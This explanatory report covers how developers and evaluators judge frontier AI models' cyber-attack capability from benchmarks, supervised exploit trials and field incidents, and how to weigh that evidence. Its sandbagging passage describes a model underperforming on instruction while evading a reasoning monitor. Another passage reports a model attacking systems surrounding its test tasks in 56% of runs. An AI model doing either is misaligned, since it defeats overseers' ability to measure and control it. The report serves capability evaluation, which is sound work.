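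The word "hardened" is difficult to apply in practice. Someone could reasonably call the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, a novel attack on a hardened target. That would meet the second condition for Critical. But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published a few weeks later, still rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI may have thought that Hugging Face wasn't hardened enough, or that the unreleased model had done the difficult parts, and the definition doesn't settle either question.

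Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI still applied the existing definition of Critical in September.

### How OpenAI reached its first Critical rating

OpenAI used to test models for High cyber capability with capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High, and in February 2026 treated one as High for the first time.

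OpenAI retired both tests because they were saturated by the time it assessed GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes harder replacements, along with outside tests by Irregular.

| Test | What the model must do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 99.2% (pass@4) | 68.7% (pass@4) |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
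| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks, at least once each | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Luck can't easily explain these differences. If the two models were equally good at Sandbox Bench, a split this uneven in GPT-6 Astra's favour would happen about 0.2% of the time. All but one of the vulnerabilities in that test were zero-days, so published answers can't explain the result either.

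GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated this score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI responded by building a second version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On this version, GPT-6 Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two zero-days. The perfect score alone would have been weak evidence, because a model with a good memory and modest skill might have got it too.

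The closest thing to field evidence came from trials on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave GPT-6 Astra source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts could supervise and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the search. GPT-6 Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours. When the experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the defences in the public release, they had the model try again on the official version, and it succeeded after 12 more hours. In another trial, it took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

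Nobody steered the search, so these trials leave much less doubt than most announced zero-days about how much credit the model deserves. The discovery that defences were missing also shows why someone should check a success before reporting it. But OpenAI describes its targets as "including" a browser and an operating system, and doesn't say whether GPT-6 Astra failed on any others. It is also withholding the products' names while the makers fix the flaws, so outsiders can't yet check the results.

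Irregular's findings were less alarming in that it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. But seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35% on them. Irregular also ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI's trials allowed web searches.

OpenAI gave the successes more weight than the failures. That is reasonable for the claim that GPT-6 Astra can break into some hardened software, because one verified success is enough. But the definition of Critical requires "many" systems, and two targets are too few to show that. Irregular's 86 solved challenges are better evidence of breadth because they included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, though none of those targets was fully hardened.

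OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations that informed its Critical assessment separately from "additional informational assessments", making it easier than before to see which evidence OpenAI relies on.

Field events have also led to new tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never tried. The test measures willingness to attack, so GPT-6 Astra's result is not evidence that it lacks the ability.

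### Anthropic's cards and AISI's reports

Anthropic's system cards have also moved from puzzles towards real code. The card for Mythos Preview, from April 2026, still included Cybench, on which the model scored 100%. Epoch AI notes that the card for Mythos 5, released in June, discusses a private benchmark based on OSS-Fuzz, in which models must find flaws as well as exploit them. The card for Claude Opus 5 no longer included CyberGym either.

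Anthropic's public case for withholding Mythos Preview relied heavily on zero-days the model had found, so field evidence can influence a release decision even when no formal threshold requires it.

Several developers report results on CyScenarioBench, which allows a rare comparison between them. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the figures it collected in June were comparable.

| Model | Average success rate on CyScenarioBench |
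|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% |

Google published Gemini 3 Pro's score in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework. GPT-5.6 Sol later averaged 27% and GPT-6 Astra 59%. Each of the ten challenges can change a score by up to 10 percentage points. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence of a difference in capability, while GPT-6 Astra's lead is much stronger evidence.

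AISI's latest cyber report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026), relies on a simulation called Zero Energy, which it describes as an enterprise network whose security design had been reviewed. AISI developed its recent ranges in consultation with Britain's NCSC, which sees evidence of real attacks. Knowledge of real attacks can make a simulation more realistic, so this consultation is another way to combine field evidence with testing.

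*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the result by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now. The agency also says that the AI tools criminals currently use give a typical attacker no new capability. This is consistent with its warning because the test used a stronger model with its safeguards off. But the fastest run cost only about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), so money would not stop many attackers who obtained an equally capable model without safeguards.

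### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI's index of about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploitation, compares each model with the trend since early 2025.

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

The intervals overlap, so the index is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend than of its exact lead over GPT-5.5.

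An index like this averages out the quirks of any one benchmark, but it mixes different measurements. Most of the tests count success on a single attempt, while OpenAI's simulated networks count any success in 16 attempts. One benchmark tests defence, and another only tests whether a model can turn plain English into computer commands. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is Anthropic's set of 405 smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Those attacks are public, so a model may remember some of them.

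Other choices probably made the index understate the lead. Epoch AI left out Mythos Preview's successes on AISI's simulated industrial system, because AISI hadn't published the average number of steps completed. It also left out some of Anthropic's results on real code. The omitted results are consistent with the index, and Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a large advance in exploitation.

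Epoch AI had to rely on vulnerability counts and reports from Anthropic's partners to judge how well Mythos Preview could discover flaws. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Amazon's cloud division said the model was better than earlier ones and had helped to strengthen some of its best-tested software. The counts rose sharply, but spending on the search did too, so Epoch AI couldn't tell how much better the model was than earlier ones on the same budget.

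The field evidence was good enough to show what Mythos Preview could do, but not to compare it with other models. The benchmarks were better for comparison because different models had attempted the same tasks. Epoch AI also connects finding flaws with exploiting them. A model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real, which probably explains part of Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms.

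### What a success or a failure is worth

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a reader started out 20% confident (odds of 1 to 4) that a system was strong. Success on a single scan announced beforehand, with a likelihood ratio of 20, raised that confidence to 83%. A report of at least one success in 1,000 scans, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, raised it from 20% to only 28%.

Failures work in the same way, with ratios below 1. This table also starts from 20% confidence and uses invented probabilities.

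| Evidence | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public field success | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 15% |
| Failure on a test with poor tools and a small budget | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 14% |
| Failure on a well-matched test with good tools and a large budget | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 1% |

A lack of public field successes barely lowers the reader's confidence that an AI system has dangerous cyber capability, because a strong system may also have none. Results from a poorly designed test change that confidence almost as little, while results from a well-designed test can nearly settle whether the system has the capability.

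A well-matched test must be hard enough to require the same skills as the attack in question. Otherwise, a middling score doesn't show where the model's ability ends. But the tasks shouldn't be much harder than the attack, because a model could fail every one of Irregular's top challenges and still break into a company that hasn't patched an old flaw.

Refusals can also make a model look weak. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a biology test that OpenAI gave it, but would have scored 90% if every refusal had counted as correct. The true figure is probably in between. To rule out a dangerous ability, an evaluator therefore has to either count refusals as correct or test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

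A model might fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The monitor had caught nearly all such cases with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. GPT-6 Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag by choice. But a low score from a model with this ability is somewhat less reassuring than the same score from an older one.

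Evaluators can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent, given how strong the system is. Suppose a reader starts at 20% confidence and sees results from two benchmarks, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the results are independent, the combined ratio is 25 and the reader's confidence rises to 86%. If the second benchmark uses the same published flaws as the first, it may add almost nothing, and the reader's confidence should stay near 56%, the level after the first benchmark alone.

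### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to handle such connections. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with an arrow from each one to those it affects. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities given the values of the quantities that affect it. When somebody enters new evidence, software recalculates the probabilities throughout the network.

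A small causal network, invented as an example, could help evaluators interpret an announced zero-day. In it, the model's strength and the size of the search both affect whether the developer finds a serious flaw.

| Model and search | Chance of a serious find |
|---|---|
| Strong model, large search | 95% |
| Strong model, small search | 50% |
| Weak model, large search | 60% |
| Weak model, small search | 2.5% |

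Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is strong, and the search is equally likely to be large or small. A strong model then has a 72.5% chance of finding something, averaged over the two sizes of search, and a weak model has a 31.25% chance. After an announcement of a find, the chance that the model is strong is

(0.2 × 0.725) / (0.2 × 0.725 + 0.8 × 0.3125) ≈ 37%

If the developer then reveals that the search was large, the figure falls to 28%, whereas a small search raises it to 83%. The size of the search changes how strong the find is as evidence, even though it is not evidence about the model by itself. A fixed likelihood ratio for "the developer found a zero-day" would not account for this.

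A network can also combine expert opinion with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of imaginary observations. For example, an expert's estimate that a type of attack succeeds 10% of the time might count as 1 success in 10 attempts. If testers then record 5 successes in 30 real attempts, the combined estimate is 6 in 40, or 15%. The expert's estimate matters less as testers collect more data.

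The proposal makes assumptions visible, so people can see which probability or arrow in the network they disagree about. But it can't supply missing data. Developers seldom publish the figures that matter most for zero-days, such as the number of failed searches, and a network full of guesses would produce answers that look more precise than they are. Jackson and colleagues use phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) as their case study and expect the first networks to answer only narrow questions.

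### Acting before verification

The main argument for acting on unverified field reports is that verification can come too late to prevent harm. In April 2026, outsiders could check almost none of the flaws that Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found. A software maker that waited for proof would have lost months it could have used to hire reviewers and speed up its patches, while other developers' models were catching up.

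OpenAI faced a similar decision and chose caution, although its evidence came from internal tests rather than field reports. Based on expert assessments and a few days of test results, it announced on August 7 that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra. It tightened security and paused model work that didn't meet the new standard. A fuller assessment on September 1 confirmed the rating. If OpenAI had waited for that assessment, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker safeguards.

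Acting early can delay model development, use more computing power, and slow down defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a longer delay to its largest planned run, and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Some of this was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, so the early rating accounts for only part of the delays and extra computing. OpenAI also expected GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to hinder some legitimate security work, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities.

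People who want to wait for verification can also point to the false alarms that have used up maintainers' time. Acting on an unchecked report can even make software less safe, as one of the fixes Anthropic's scanner proposed for curl would have done. If governments and customers respond to every dramatic announcement, developers have more reason to make such announcements, and people may stop listening before a serious one arrives.

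A precaution is worth taking if the probability that the danger is real is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of harm, it is worth taking at any probability above 20%, so even the weak report that leaves a reader at 28% is enough. If the precaution costs $4 million, the probability has to exceed 80%, and only evidence like the announced scan would justify it.

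An unverified claim about a model can support low-burden, reversible steps, such as preparing to patch faster or restricting access for a few weeks. Burdensome or lasting restrictions need better evidence. Maintainers, however, should normally check a report of a single flaw before changing the code, because they can often do so within hours.

### A comparison by kind of evidence

The table applies this reasoning to the main kinds of evidence. The entries under "Can rule out" assume that evaluators gave the model good tools, a large budget and no reason to refuse.

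| Evidence | Can rule in | Can rule out | Main bias | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | Single hacking skills | Long unaided attacks, if the model fails easy puzzles | Published answers and shortcuts inflate scores | Audited logs and results on new puzzles |
| Simulated networks | Whole attacks on networks with similar defences | Such attacks, if the model fails many runs | Missing defenders make attacks easier | Active defenders and results at several budgets |
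| Benchmarks of past flaws | Skill at reproducing or exploiting known flaws | That skill, if the model fails on exploitable flaws | Memory inflates scores, and impossible tasks lower them | Flaws newer than the model, and the share of tasks that are achievable |
| Supervised trials on current software | Unaided discovery and exploitation on the chosen targets | Little, unless there are many targets and runs | Developers may report only the successes | A list of targets fixed in advance, and every failure |
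| Credited zero-days and CVE counts | That the model and the people using it can find real flaws | Nothing | Failed searches stay unpublished | Runs, costs, human help and maintainers' verdicts |
| Bug bounty rankings | That the system can find valid flaws in live software | Nothing | Volume and easy targets raise the rank | Acceptance rates, severity and number of targets scanned |
| Attacks by criminals | That attackers use AI, and sometimes that it helps them | Nothing | Stealthy attacks go unseen, and AI's role is often a guess | Recovered prompts and a comparison with attacks without AI |
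| Break-ins during tests | That models can enter some real systems without a human attacker | Nothing | Developers investigate themselves, and failed attempts rarely become public | Independent access to logs, and details of the victim's defences |
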